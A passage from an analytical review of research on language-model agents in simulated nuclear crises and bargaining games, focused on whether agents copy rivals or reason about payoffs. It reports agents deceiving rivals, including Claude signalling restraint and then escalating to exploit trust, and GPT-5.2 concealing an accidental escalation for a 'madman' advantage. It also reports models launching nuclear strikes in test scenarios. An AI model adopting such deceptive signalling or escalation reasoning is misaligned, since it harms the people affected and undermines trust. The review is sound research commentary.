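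The agents lead two fictional states that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has the better nuclear arsenal (1,944 warheads against 347), and Beta has the larger army (140 divisions against 16). Each side starts with an intelligence report on the other's leader. Alpha learns that Beta's leader is erratic and takes dangerous risks, and Beta learns that Alpha's leader is inexperienced and obsessed with credibility. Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

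### How a turn works

Each turn, an agent goes through three steps, and the software passes its answers from each step to the next. It first reflects on the situation, how far it can trust its rival, and how good its own judgement is. It then forecasts the rival's next move. Finally, it chooses its private action and writes a public signal, which states the move it intends to make and often adds a threat. The two sides move simultaneously and see each other's signals only on the following turn, so a warning that Arden issues on turn 6 can't affect Belmar's move until turn 7.

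The options run from −95 points (complete surrender) to 1,000. The table shows the ten nuclear ones and, for comparison, one conventional attack.

| Points | Option | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Launches a full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announces that it is considering nuclear weapons |
| 175 | Nuclear Posturing | Moves tactical nuclear weapons forward |
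| 250 | Nuclear Demonstration | Sets off a test explosion |
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | Targets the rival's forces and demands withdrawal |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Strikes a military target |
| 575 | Escalatory Nuclear Action | Strikes a base in the rival's homeland |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Makes several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targets major cities and demands surrender |
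| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Prepares a strike on the cities |
| 1,000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Destroys the capital and other cities |

Two of the highest options, 850 and 950, are threats, yet they score above actual nuclear strikes. Payne reports that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use, but he counts every game that reached 450 points or more, so the figure may include games in which the agents only made threats.

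Each agent's prompt contains a panel showing the rival's signal and action for each of the last five turns, with a label for whether the signal matched the action. Payne also writes that both sides see the complete history, so the prompt may contain more than the panel. If the rival took a nuclear-level action that went far beyond its signal, a note of it stays in the prompt for ten turns or more, although its stated weight fades by about 15% per turn. An agent that copies its rival therefore has plenty to copy, and some of the most hostile moves stay in its prompt the longest.

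After both sides have moved, the software shifts territory towards the side that chose the higher option, in proportion to the gap, and a territorial lead of 5 wins the game. Suppose Belmar expects Arden to move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175). Belmar would keep its territory by doing the same, lose some by stopping at 125, and gain some by going to 250. An agent that notices this has a reason to match its rival and a stronger reason to choose the next option up. But fighting wears down both sides' forces, and nuclear fighting does so fastest.

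Copying and payoff reasoning therefore lead to similar moves as long as the rival keeps doing the same thing. The moves differ when an agent expects the rival to do something new, because an agent that reasons about payoffs prepares for the change, while one that copies still repeats the rival's last move. The agents recorded a forecast every turn, so researchers can find the turns when an agent expected a change.

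### Threats, nuclear moves and the missing baseline

Both sides reached at least nuclear signalling in 20 of the 21 games. Payne also counted how often a rival backed off on the turn after a threat or a nuclear move:

| What came first | Number | Rival then stepped down |
|---|---|---|
| A conditional threat ("if you do this, I will do that") | 285 | 27% |
| An action at 125 points or above | 268 | 25% |
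| An action at 450 points or above, as the main text reports it | Not given | 18% |
| An action at 450 points or above, as the appendix reports it | 28 | 14% |

After the other 73% of threats, the rival held or raised its level. Payne concludes that nuclear moves typically provoked counter-escalation, which sounds like two sides matching each other's escalation.

Without a baseline, Payne's figures can't show how nuclear moves affected rivals. An agent that ignored its rival and stepped down on a quarter of all turns would step down after 25% of the rival's nuclear moves and the same share of the rival's other moves. The 21 games contain about 350 moves below the nuclear level that were followed by another turn. Payne could have used these as the baseline but doesn't report how often rivals stepped down after them. A rate of 40% would mean that nuclear moves made rivals less likely to step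 down, while a rate of 10% would mean that nuclear moves had some deterrent effect.

A baseline for conditional threats would be hard to find even in the full data, because GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and threatened in about 86% of its turns. The 27% is therefore close to the rate at which GPT-5.2's opponents stepped down in general. Claude threatened in about 18% of its turns, which leaves many turns without threats for comparison, but it made only 34 threats.

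Payne's count also combines rivals that held their level with rivals that raised it, and holding a level is not copying. On turn 13 of one game, Claude carried out a limited nuclear strike (450) while GPT-5.2 was at nuclear signalling (125). If GPT-5.2 had stayed at 125 on the next turn, the count would include it among the rivals that didn't back down, although an exact copier would have gone up to 450. A copier can also step down, depending on where it stands:

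| Rival's last action | Agent's own last action | A copier's next action | How the count records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 80 | 175 | Raised |
| 175 | 175 | 175 | Held |
| 175 | 350 | 175 | Stepped down |

If two exact copiers start at 175 and 350, they swap levels every turn, and half of their nuclear moves are followed by a step down. If both start at 175, none are. So any rate up to 50% is compatible with exact copying, and also with agents that ignore each other. A better measure would be whether the gap between the two sides closes from one turn to the next, and which side closes it.

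The two figures for actions at 450 or above also need explaining. The appendix counts 12 such actions by Claude, 9 by Gemini and 7 by GPT-5.2. Each model made 14 appearances, counting a game against itself as two, and they reached that level 12, 11 and 9 times respectively, so the appendix may include only the first use in each game. Press coverage came to use a third figure, 25%. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, gives this as the rate after tactical nuclear use, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeats it. In the paper itself, 25% is the rate after any nuclear-level action, including mere announcements.

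### What the agents called matching

Agents often described their moves as matching the rival's. On turn 19 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 called a series of tactical nuclear strikes a "controlled but decisive matching move". In another game, Gemini answered Claude's nuclear pressure with what it called "my own Nuclear Demonstration" to show that the pressure had failed.

The prompts encourage this way of talking. With each action, an agent must submit a statement comparing it with the move it forecasts from its rival. An agent that goes lower than its forecast must explain why that is the best choice, and one that goes as high or higher must explain why it accepts the risk. The word itself also appears in the prompt, where the panel marks a turn "MATCHED" if the rival did what it had signalled. Because agents have to compare every move with the rival's, they will write about matching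 regardless of why they chose the move.

The agents did not always match their opponent's move when they said they did. In self-play, one Claude agent wrote that "nuclear posturing matches their demonstration level", but posturing is one rung below a demonstration. The agents saw only descriptions of the options, so Claude may have believed the two were equal.

GPT-5.2's "matching move" on turn 19 answered strikes that it expected Gemini to make, so strictly speaking it wasn't copying them. But an agent may base its predictions on its opponent's past moves. In one game, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had chosen major conventional operations for five turns and predicted that it would do so again. GPT-5.2 then used a nuclear weapon instead. An agent that expects its opponent to keep doing the same thing, and matches what it expects, will make the same moves as an agent that copies its opponent's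 past moves.

Payne takes the agents' forecasts as evidence that they understood each other. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. To judge these errors, we would need to compare them with the average error from always predicting that the rival will repeat its last move. Payne doesn't report that figure, but anyone could calculate it from the public data.

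The agents' stated reasons for not backing down could justify almost any reply. After Claude's nuclear demonstration, Gemini argued that anything less than a nuclear threat would show that brinkmanship works, and it went one rung higher than Claude. In self-play, a Claude agent argued that if it backed down after its rival's nuclear posturing, every other rival would learn that pressure succeeds, and it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, five rungs above posturing. If these written reasons reveal anything about the choice, they explain why neither agent went lower than its rival, but not why one went up a single rung and the other went up five.

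### The same model on both sides

When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and one side slowly lost territory without doing much about it. Claude's game against itself ended after seven turns. Payne reports nuclear use on turn 4, but this was probably only signalling, because he also reports that GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear level on turn 6, and it never used a nuclear weapon. A Claude agent also still described both sides as being in "nuclear signaling territory" on turn 5, the turn on which it chose actual strikes.

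Copying could explain why GPT-5.2's game stayed calm, but not why Claude's escalated. Agents that copy each other exactly escalate only by accident, so at least one of the two Claude agents must have gone further than the other's moves. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that one cause of such escalation may be training texts on nuclear strategy that dwell on threats and resolve.

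The two Claude agents also did not stay level with each other. On turn 5, one was close to defeat, with a territorial deficit of 3.95. It expected conventional strikes from its opponent, reasoned that it could not win a purely conventional contest, and turned to nuclear options. By turn 7, it was threatening cities (850) while the other agent was still at 350, and it won. It chose not to match its opponent because matching would lose the game, so it was reasoning about payoffs, at least in what it wrote.

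These games don't establish that GPT-5.2 has a weaker push towards hostility than Claude, because each model played itself only once and the scenarios differed. GPT-5.2's game tested its reliability as an ally. Claude's game was about a rising power and a declining one, and the rising power was told in its prompt that this was its moment to challenge the established order, while Gemini's game had a deadline.

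A better comparison uses three pairings in the same alliance scenario:

| Pairing | Highest action by either side | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125 | 40 turns |

Even in the same scenario, the players made a large difference. The table also allows a crude estimate of how strongly GPT-5.2 reacted to its rival. GPT-5.2's own peak in this scenario was never above 250, so the 575 in the second game was Claude's. Between the last two games, the rival's peak rose five rungs, from 125 to 575, while GPT-5.2's rose at most two, from 125 to 250, which gives a reaction slope of no more than 0.4. This estimate rests on two games and on peaks instead of turn-by-turn replies, but it is far below the slope of 1 that exact copying would give.

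Payne draws a different lesson from self-play, arguing that two agents escalate faster when they believe each other's threats. He cites Claude's seven-turn game. But by his ratings, the agents in GPT-5.2's game found each other just as credible, and they stayed at low levels of escalation for 40 turns. Credibility therefore can't explain the difference between these two games.

### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 points in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines, and its average action rose from 78 to 200. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines.

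GPT-5.2's rivals acted about as aggressively in open-ended games as in games with deadlines. Claude's average action was 187 points in open-ended games and 198 with deadlines, and Gemini's was 183 and 180. If GPT-5.2 had been matching its opponents' escalation, their averages should have risen with deadlines too. These averages cover all of each model's games, not only those against GPT-5.2, and roughly two fifths of GPT-5.2's open-ended moves came from one long game against itself, where it did have a calmer opponent. But in open-ended games against Claude and Gemini, its opponents were aggressive and it mostly did not match them.

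One game with a deadline shows how an agent that reasons about payoffs can decide to attack. In a race for mineral deposits, whoever held more territory at the end of turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15 and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. This resembles defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

The approaching deadline can't explain every case, though. Half of the games with deadlines finished more than two turns early. In a scenario with a 15-turn limit, GPT-5.2 issued its final nuclear warning (950) on turn 5. The prompt for that scenario described an imminent nuclear attack and told the agents that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another deadline scenario, the leadership faced imprisonment or execution, and the prompt told the agents to consider all options. The open-ended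 scenarios contained nothing so drastic.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario text. He mentions that GPT-5.2 remained restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, in which the software did not enforce the deadline. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison, but he gives no numbers for it. A proper test would compare two versions of one scenario whose text differs only in whether the game ends on turn 15.

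### Signals and the absence of concessions

Claude often did more than it had announced. Payne sorted its actions by level and compared each with that turn's signal:

| Claude's action | As signalled | Below the signal | Above the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 points | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 points | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Over 500 points | 40% | 0% | 60% |

In Payne's view, Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it later. Some of Claude's explanations support this, including one in which it wrote that its rival expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation". Such a plan depends on what the rival believes, whereas copying does not.

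The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. If an agent's signals and actions were unrelated, its highest actions would still usually exceed its signals, because few signals are that high, and its lowest actions rarely would. Sorting by action therefore produces part of this pattern in any inconsistent agent. Sorting by signal, and checking whether Claude's honest phase came first in each game, would be more informative.

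Eight of the 30 options are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no agent took one in about 650 choices. The mildest action any agent chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming and suggests that training may have made the models able to escalate but not to give in.

The models' refusal to back down does little to separate the possible causes. A model that copied its rival would not concede, because no rival had made a concession to copy. A model that reasoned about payoffs would also have good reason not to concede, since a less escalatory action loses territory. The prompts also warned that backing down would make allies defect in the alliance scenario and invite challenges around the world in the scenarios about rising and declining powers. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League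 and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players did find ways out of a crisis between nuclear powers, so the refusal to back down may result from Payne's scenarios as much as from the models.

### Accidents as a natural experiment

Payne added random accidents to the tournament for realism, and they may be its most useful feature for measuring mirroring. When an agent chose a nuclear-level action, the software could randomly raise it by one to three rungs. Only that agent learned that the increase was an accident. Accidents occurred on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. Alpha, which played the aggressor in every game, had 34 of them and Beta had 12.

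No agent told its rival that a move had been unintended, although agents were prompted to consider doing so. Some saw an advantage in keeping quiet. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "madman" window, because its rival might now believe GPT-5.2 would escalate unpredictably. Rivals took the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a "consistent escalation bias".

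Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's actions by their character when circumstances are the cause. The agents could not have known which moves were accidents. Judging by the percentages for each model, agents went well beyond their signals roughly 105 times. The recorded actions seem to include accidental escalations, so up to 46 of those cases could have been accidents, possibly including some of Claude's.

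These accidents let a researcher test whether Belmar is reacting to Arden. When Arden's moves and Belmar's replies rise together, Belmar may be reacting to Arden, or both may be reacting to an approaching deadline. An accident raises Arden's move at random, so if Belmar's next move is higher than it would otherwise have been, the accident must be the cause.

Suppose Arden moves its tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) several times, and accidents turn some of these moves into nuclear threats (350), two rungs higher. If Belmar's next action is on average one rung higher after the accidents than after the same intended move without one, Belmar's reaction slope is 0.5. An exact copier would go up two rungs, while a payoff reasoner that treated the crisis as a game of chicken might go down.

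No one appears to have published this analysis by October 2026. Payne quotes what agents wrote about the accidents but does not report how their next moves differed. The public data should be sufficient, since they contain 90 fields per turn, including accidents, and seem to preserve the intended moves. Payne could establish, for example, that both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lower option (950 in one game and 725 in the other) and an accident raised it to all-out war.

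The chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the agent had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Agents that saw more danger therefore had more accidents, so a fair comparison has to use turns with the same rating. This may not matter much in practice, because the accident rate suggests that agents rated the risk as high nearly every time. There were 46 accidents in at most about 310 nuclear-level actions, a rate of about 15%.

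The accident may also affect the rival in more than one way. Payne's list of events has the software move territory before it applies the accident, so an accident would change the record that the rival reads but not the border. If the code works in a different order, the rival may be responding to lost territory. The rival's panel also flags a large accidental jump as a major escalation beyond the signal, and an agent might react to that label as well as to the move.

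Because the players move simultaneously, Belmar chooses its action on turn 6 before it can know about Arden's accident on that turn. Researchers can use this to check the method. If Belmar's moves are already higher on accident turns than on comparison turns, the two sets of turns differ in some way other than the accident. To measure Belmar's response to the accident, researchers should look only at turn 7, because by turn 8 Belmar is also reacting to whatever Arden did after its accident.

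Two of the 46 accidents fell on the last turn of a game, so there are at most 44 replies to analyze. The estimated slope would have a margin of error of about 0.5 either way if replies typically vary by about three rungs around their average, accidents add two rungs on average, and about 220 turns without accidents are available for comparison. That is enough to distinguish an exact copier from an agent that doesn't react, but not to tell either from an agent halfway between them. The real margin would be wider because replies from the same game resemble each other, and separate estimates for the three models would be very rough.

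The slope would reflect both copying and payoff reasoning, because an agent that thinks its rival's jump was deliberate has good reason to revise its plans. The forecasts could help separate the two. If an agent's action rises after an accident but its forecast of the rival's next move doesn't, the agent is not simply preparing for what it expects. If both rise, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may have formed its forecast by copying the rival's last move.

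The agent that had the accident provides a second test. It knows it did not intend the higher move, which is now on the record. If it returns to the level it had chosen, it isn't just continuing the record. If it stays at the higher level, it may be repeating its own last move, or it may have decided to benefit from the mistake, as GPT-5.2 did with its "madman" window.

New runs could separate the causes better than the existing data. Payne's code would let researchers stop a game after an accident and replay the rival's next turn many times in three versions. In the first, the accident never happened. In the second, it happened but the rival doesn't know it was an accident, as in the tournament. In the third, the rival learns from the prompt that the higher move was a technical failure. The rival still sees the hostile move in the third version, but it is no longer evidence of the other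 side's intentions. An agent that copies its opponent's moves should react as strongly as in the second version, while one that retaliates against deliberate harm, or escalates because it expects further attacks, should react less.

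## Wargame experiments that change goals, prompts, language or messages

The accidents in Payne's tournament changed single moves at random. Other researchers change what agents read before they move, such as their goal, their instructions, the language of the prompt or the other side's messages. The opponent's behavior affects what such a change can show about mirroring. Suppose Arden and Belmar both have an own push of 10 and a reaction slope of 0.8, so both settle at 50. Now suppose a new instruction halves the own push of any agent that reads it.

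| Who reads the instruction | Arden's level | Belmar's level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 |
| Arden, against a replayed Belmar fixed at 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Arden, against a live Belmar | 36.1 | 38.9 |
| Both, in a live game | 25 | 25 |

With Belmar's moves fixed, only the instruction can explain Arden's drop of 5 steps. When both agents read the instruction in a live game, hostility drops by 25 steps, because each also reacts to a calmer opponent. But two agents that ignored each other would show the same drop if the instruction directly lowered each one's hostility by 25 steps. An experiment that changes both sides of a live game therefore can't show how much of the effect comes from the agents' reactions to each other, except on the first turn, when neither has seen the other move.

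### Goals, training text or the models themselves

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. AI players controlled both sides and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear.

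They suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than the models' dispositions. Panda and Reddie instead suggest that it comes from the training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy, such as those of Kahn and Thomas Schelling, are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires their rivals to believe them, while officials mostly discuss their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation but do not test it.

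Payne looks for an explanation in the models themselves, particularly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards replies people prefer. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 behaved as if avoiding escalation mattered more than winning, and he suggests it may have learned this from being rewarded for diplomatic language. Claude accepted the risk of escalation in order to win. Payne's hypothesis explains restraint in GPT-5.2's case, although Panda and Reddie describe it as an explanation of why models escalate. GPT-5.2 also behaved differently under deadlines, which fits League and Dawson's view as well, since a deadline is part of the game.

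The three views imply different things about mirroring. If goals drive escalation, the new goal raised Red's own push to escalate, and Blue, whose goal had not changed, escalated only in response to Red. If training text drives escalation, models may have learned how to answer threats as well as how to make them, so their reaction slopes would be high whatever their goal. If escalation comes from how each model was trained, different models should behave differently in the same game, as GPT-5.2 and Claude did in Payne's alliance scenario. None of these views establishes whether an agent that answers a threat is copying its opponent or calculating its response.

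The goal probably did matter in League and Dawson's game, even though they had only "a few runs" of each version. If they had three runs of each, and all three runs of the last version turned nuclear while the other six did not, chance would produce that split only once in 84 times. The bigger problem is that the runs don't explain why their first two versions stayed calm when Payne's games did not. Payne's agents had set goals and a menu of moves. League and Dawson's agents had neither, and they acknowledge that either difference could be responsible.

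The goal may also lead to escalation because it resembles text the model was trained on. Many texts about coercion open with something like an order to settle a dispute on one's own terms, so such an order could prompt a model to continue in the same vein. The two calm versions are evidence against the idea that models escalate in any crisis, but not against this narrower explanation. In a separate set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the game. Two agents that reproduced a historical war in this way would seem to retaliate against each other, even though their reaction slopes were zero.

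League and Dawson propose a test with one scenario and one fixed model version, in which researchers vary whether players choose moves freely or from a menu, and whether the game or the player sets the goals. They estimate that it needs a few hundred runs. With 300, each comparison would be between two groups of 150 games, usually enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points in the share of games that turn nuclear. But a test on one model can't compare training texts or training methods, so it could confirm the effect of goals without ruling out those two explanations.

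### New instructions for all eight nations

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model they expected to escalate readily because it has had little safety training. They changed either the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, and ran ten games of each version.

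| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Private planning about risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private planning about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear actions from about six across the ten games to none. Both planning prompts changed only what the agents had to write about privately before they acted.

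The planning prompt about risks is the most relevant to payoff reasoning. Agents given this prompt had to balance their objectives against the chance of "unintended and undesired adversary responses", which is close to working out what each move would provoke. If they did so, thinking about consequences made them less hostile. But the prompt also hints that restraint is the right answer, and the de-escalation prompt explicitly asks for it. The research summary warning that adversaries might misread the agents' actions had little effect, so having to write about the risks may matter more than being told about them.

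Every nation faced seven live opponents under the same new condition. If each nation's hostility fell by 0.5 points for every one-point fall in the others' average, the de-escalation prompt would directly cause only half of the 3.6-point fall, and the other nations' calmer behaviour would cause the rest. If nations ignored each other, the prompt would directly cause the whole fall.

In a game that starts at peace, a prompt that lowers only the agents' own push should cut hostility by the same proportion every day, while one that lowers their reaction slope should cut it by a growing proportion. The actual reduction averaged 57% over the two weeks but was only 42% on the last day (from 11.1 to 6.5). At the lowest temperature, it averaged 48% and was 40% on the last day. Perhaps the growing record of past moves made the nations more hostile under every condition, which would be consistent with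 copying. With ten games per version, the pattern could also be due to chance.

Temperature affects escalation without changing the moves on record or the value of a move. A lower temperature may reduce escalation by making accidental moves less frequent. A random choice can raise a nation's daily score by 60 points but lower it by only 2, so more randomness tends to raise scores even before any nation reacts. This complicates the original comparison between models, because Rivera and colleagues ran Llama at a temperature of 0.5 and the others at 1. Llama had the lowest score in the neutral scenario, and its lower temperature may partly explain why.

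Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, also changed the prompt in a live game. Models played six roles in the dispute over Greenland, including the United States, Denmark and Greenland. All eight models became more escalatory when the scenario presented American coercion as a real possibility, and prompts that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual rate. Adl and Williams had predicted the rise, reasoning that coercive moves provoke a backlash. But the prompt described the threat before anyone had moved, so the description alone could have made the agents more hostile. If a backlash were the cause, the difference should grow after the first round.

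### English and Japanese prompts with a fixed history

Touchent (2026) removed the live opponent in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. The model advises Alpha, which competes with Beta for a resource. Each side picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 9 arms nuclear weapons and 10 launches them, but Beta has no nuclear weapons and can't go above 8. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, and the model chooses only Alpha's move in the tenth and final round. A launch wins the game by destroying Beta, which can't retaliate.

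The prompt mentions neither civilians nor ethics. Touchent ran it 30 times per language on each of nine models, in three situations. The table gives launch rates in English and then in Japanese for five of the models.

| Model | Alpha losing | Tied | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
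| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

The other four models launched in most runs in both languages. Switching from English to another language did not always make models more cautious. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run.

Because the history was the same in every language, these differences can't come from a calmer opponent. The translations, which Claude Opus 4.6 produced, could explain part of them, but a further experiment makes it unlikely that they explain everything. Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. With Alpha winning, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English itself raised the launch rate, which was 40% without any language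 instruction.

The study's rules allow a small check for mirroring, though it was not designed to measure it. Beta's last move was 8 in every history, and Claude also chooses 8 in all the restrained replies that Touchent prints in full. A side that applies more pressure than its rival gains 5% of the resource for each level of difference. In the tied situation, where each side holds 30%, Alpha could play 9 and be certain to win by at least 35% to 30% without launching anything. In both printed Opus replies, the model chooses 8 and accepts the risk of a tie. We would expect a model that copies its rival to match the last move even when a better one is available, but Opus may have overlooked 9 or seen no point in arming twice.

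Rewriting Beta's last move as 3 would test whether the model copies Beta or chooses moves by their payoff. A model that copies would drop to 3, while one that chooses the best payoff for winning without launching would still play 8 or 9, because higher pressure gains more. Each run takes a single reply from the model, so the test would need little compute.

Wording can also change how often models match. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models responded to written geopolitical scenarios, not to a live rival, and could negotiate, match or escalate. They generally favoured matching in scenarios about avoiding losses and negotiating in scenarios about making gains. They escalated only once in more than 700 valid decisions in English. A high rate of matching in a crisis game may therefore partly reflect how the designers described the crisis.

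### Messages before each move

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let each agent send one short message before every move. In economics, cheap talk means messages that are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Each of four open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds live against a copy of itself.

They played four games with two moves, A and B. One was the prisoner's dilemma, where A corresponds to holding back. The others were snowdrift (also called chicken); stag hunt, in which A is the better move only if the other side also plays it; and harmony, in which A is always the better move. Each game had six descriptions, which presented it as, for example, business, friendship or diplomacy. There were 100 pairs for every combination, with and without messages, or 19,200 pairs in total.

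Lorè and colleagues found that messages reduced how often an agent changed its move between consecutive rounds, from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and description, 71 became significantly more stable and five less stable. Those five all involved games about friendship or teamwork.

A stable agent could be one that attacks every round, but in practice the agents mostly settled on holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds in which both held back rose from 42% to 72%, and the share in which both attacked fell from 25% to 8%. Allowing messages also made war less common in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, where agents likewise faced a live partner.

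The games without messages show that agents can make matching moves without copying each other's last move. Two of the models, Qwen and Granite, changed their move in more than 90% of rounds. In snowdrift, most of their pairs alternated perfectly, and in most of those pairs both agents played A, then both played B, then both played A again. These agents matched within every round, but each was playing the opposite of its partner's previous move. Lorè and colleagues point out that two tit-for-tat players could never produce this pattern, because after a round in which both played A, both would play A again. The models may avoid repeating their own last answer, but the researchers did not test this or swap the labels A and B.

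They also replayed recorded games without a live partner. They kept the history fixed, deleted only the partner's latest message, and calculated how likely the agent was to change its move. For Qwen, the message reduced switching by 13 percentage points in the replays, compared with 83 points in live games. For Granite, it had almost no effect in the replays but reduced switching by 73.5 points in live games.

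The gap shows that the latest message explains little of the live effect. Feedback between the agents may not explain the rest, because the recorded games had included messages from the start, so their histories were already fairly stable and still contained the earlier messages. An agent's own messages could also have steadied it. Four irrelevant sentences, beginning with "The sky is blue", reduced Qwen's switching by 7 points when the prompt presented them as unrelated text, but increased it by 8 when they appeared to come from the partner.

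In another replay, the researchers changed both the partner's last move and its message. When the partner had just played A, a message about putting its own score first made Granite's play 20 points less stable than a message about mutual benefit did. When the partner had just played B, the selfish message made Granite's play 13 points more stable. The effect of a message therefore depended on both its tone and the partner's last move.

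### Changing one side only

None of these studies changes the experimental condition of only one live agent and measures how much the other changes its behavior to match. League and Dawson's third version comes closest, because only Red received a new goal, but they do not report how Blue's moves changed. If Blue became more hostile while its own prompt stayed the same, Red's moves must have caused the change.

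Researchers could run the same crisis with the new goal given to neither side, to Red alone and to both, and score each side separately. In the example at the start of this section, an instruction that only Arden reads lowers Arden's level by 13.9 steps and Belmar's by 11.1. Dividing 11.1 by 13.9 gives Belmar's reaction slope, 0.8. Belmar's starting prompt is the same with and without the instruction, so neither a shared event nor Belmar's tendency to repeat itself could produce the drop in its level. League and Dawson's proposed test would need only one more condition, in which the game sets a goal for only one side.

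Calming one side would be more informative than provoking it, because copying and payoff reasoning often predict the same reply to an attack but different replies to restraint. Researchers could give Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation prompt to Arden alone and see whether Belmar de-escalates too. Payoff reasoning might also lead Belmar to stay peaceful to protect future gains, so the result would be clearest in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, when both agents know it is the last.

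## Anger and tone in bargaining and dispute dialogues

Agents in a dispute over a purchase can insult, threaten, apologize, offer terms or walk away, and they often do several of these in one message. When an agent turns hostile, it may be responding to the other side's tone, offer, or both.

### How people quarrel over a jersey

In *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) had people from more than 75 countries role-play the same dispute by text. The buyer paid $75 for what was supposed to be a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey, a present for a terminally ill nephew, but received a different player's. According to the seller's instructions, the website never promised a particular player and all sales are final. Each side has already posted an insulting review of the other. They can negotiate over a refund, the two reviews and an apology. Participants earned a bonus of up to $3, depending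 on how much they got of what they had said they wanted, or $0.70 if the talks failed.

About 18% of the disputes ended in an impasse, compared with 3.5% in CaSiNo, a similar corpus in which people make deals over a camping trip. Hale and colleagues explain that people making a deal look for gains and can usually find another partner, while disputants are stuck with a relationship that has already gone wrong.

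To track anger, the researchers had GPT-4o read each message along with the dialogue before it and divide one point among joy, anger, fear, sadness, surprise, compassion and neutral. In the examples they gave it, a polite request to return the jersey scores 1 for neutral, and a threat to report the other side to the authorities scores 1 for anger. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 2,025 of the human disputes. Despite its title, the study contains no disputes between agents. The anger scores correlated at 0.54 with the frustration participants reported afterwards.

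Both papers plot average anger turn by turn, separately for disputes that people settled and those they didn't. Buyers started out angrier than sellers in both groups. In the unsettled disputes, sellers returned the anger and buyers grew angrier still, which looks like the conflict spiral Pruitt describes. In the settled ones, sellers stayed calm and buyers cooled down. Sellers in the settled disputes also began with more compassion, and buyers returned it.

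Sorting disputes by how they ended can produce part of this pattern even if neither side reacts to the other. Suppose half of all buyers and half of all sellers are angry from the start, independently of each other, and stay that way. Talks fail 5% of the time if neither is angry, 15% if one is and 40% if both are. The overall failure rate is then 19%, close to the actual rate, and sellers are angry in 73% of the failed disputes but only 45% of the settled ones. This example doesn't explain why buyers' anger rose or fell during the talks, but people may calm down because they can see a settlement coming.

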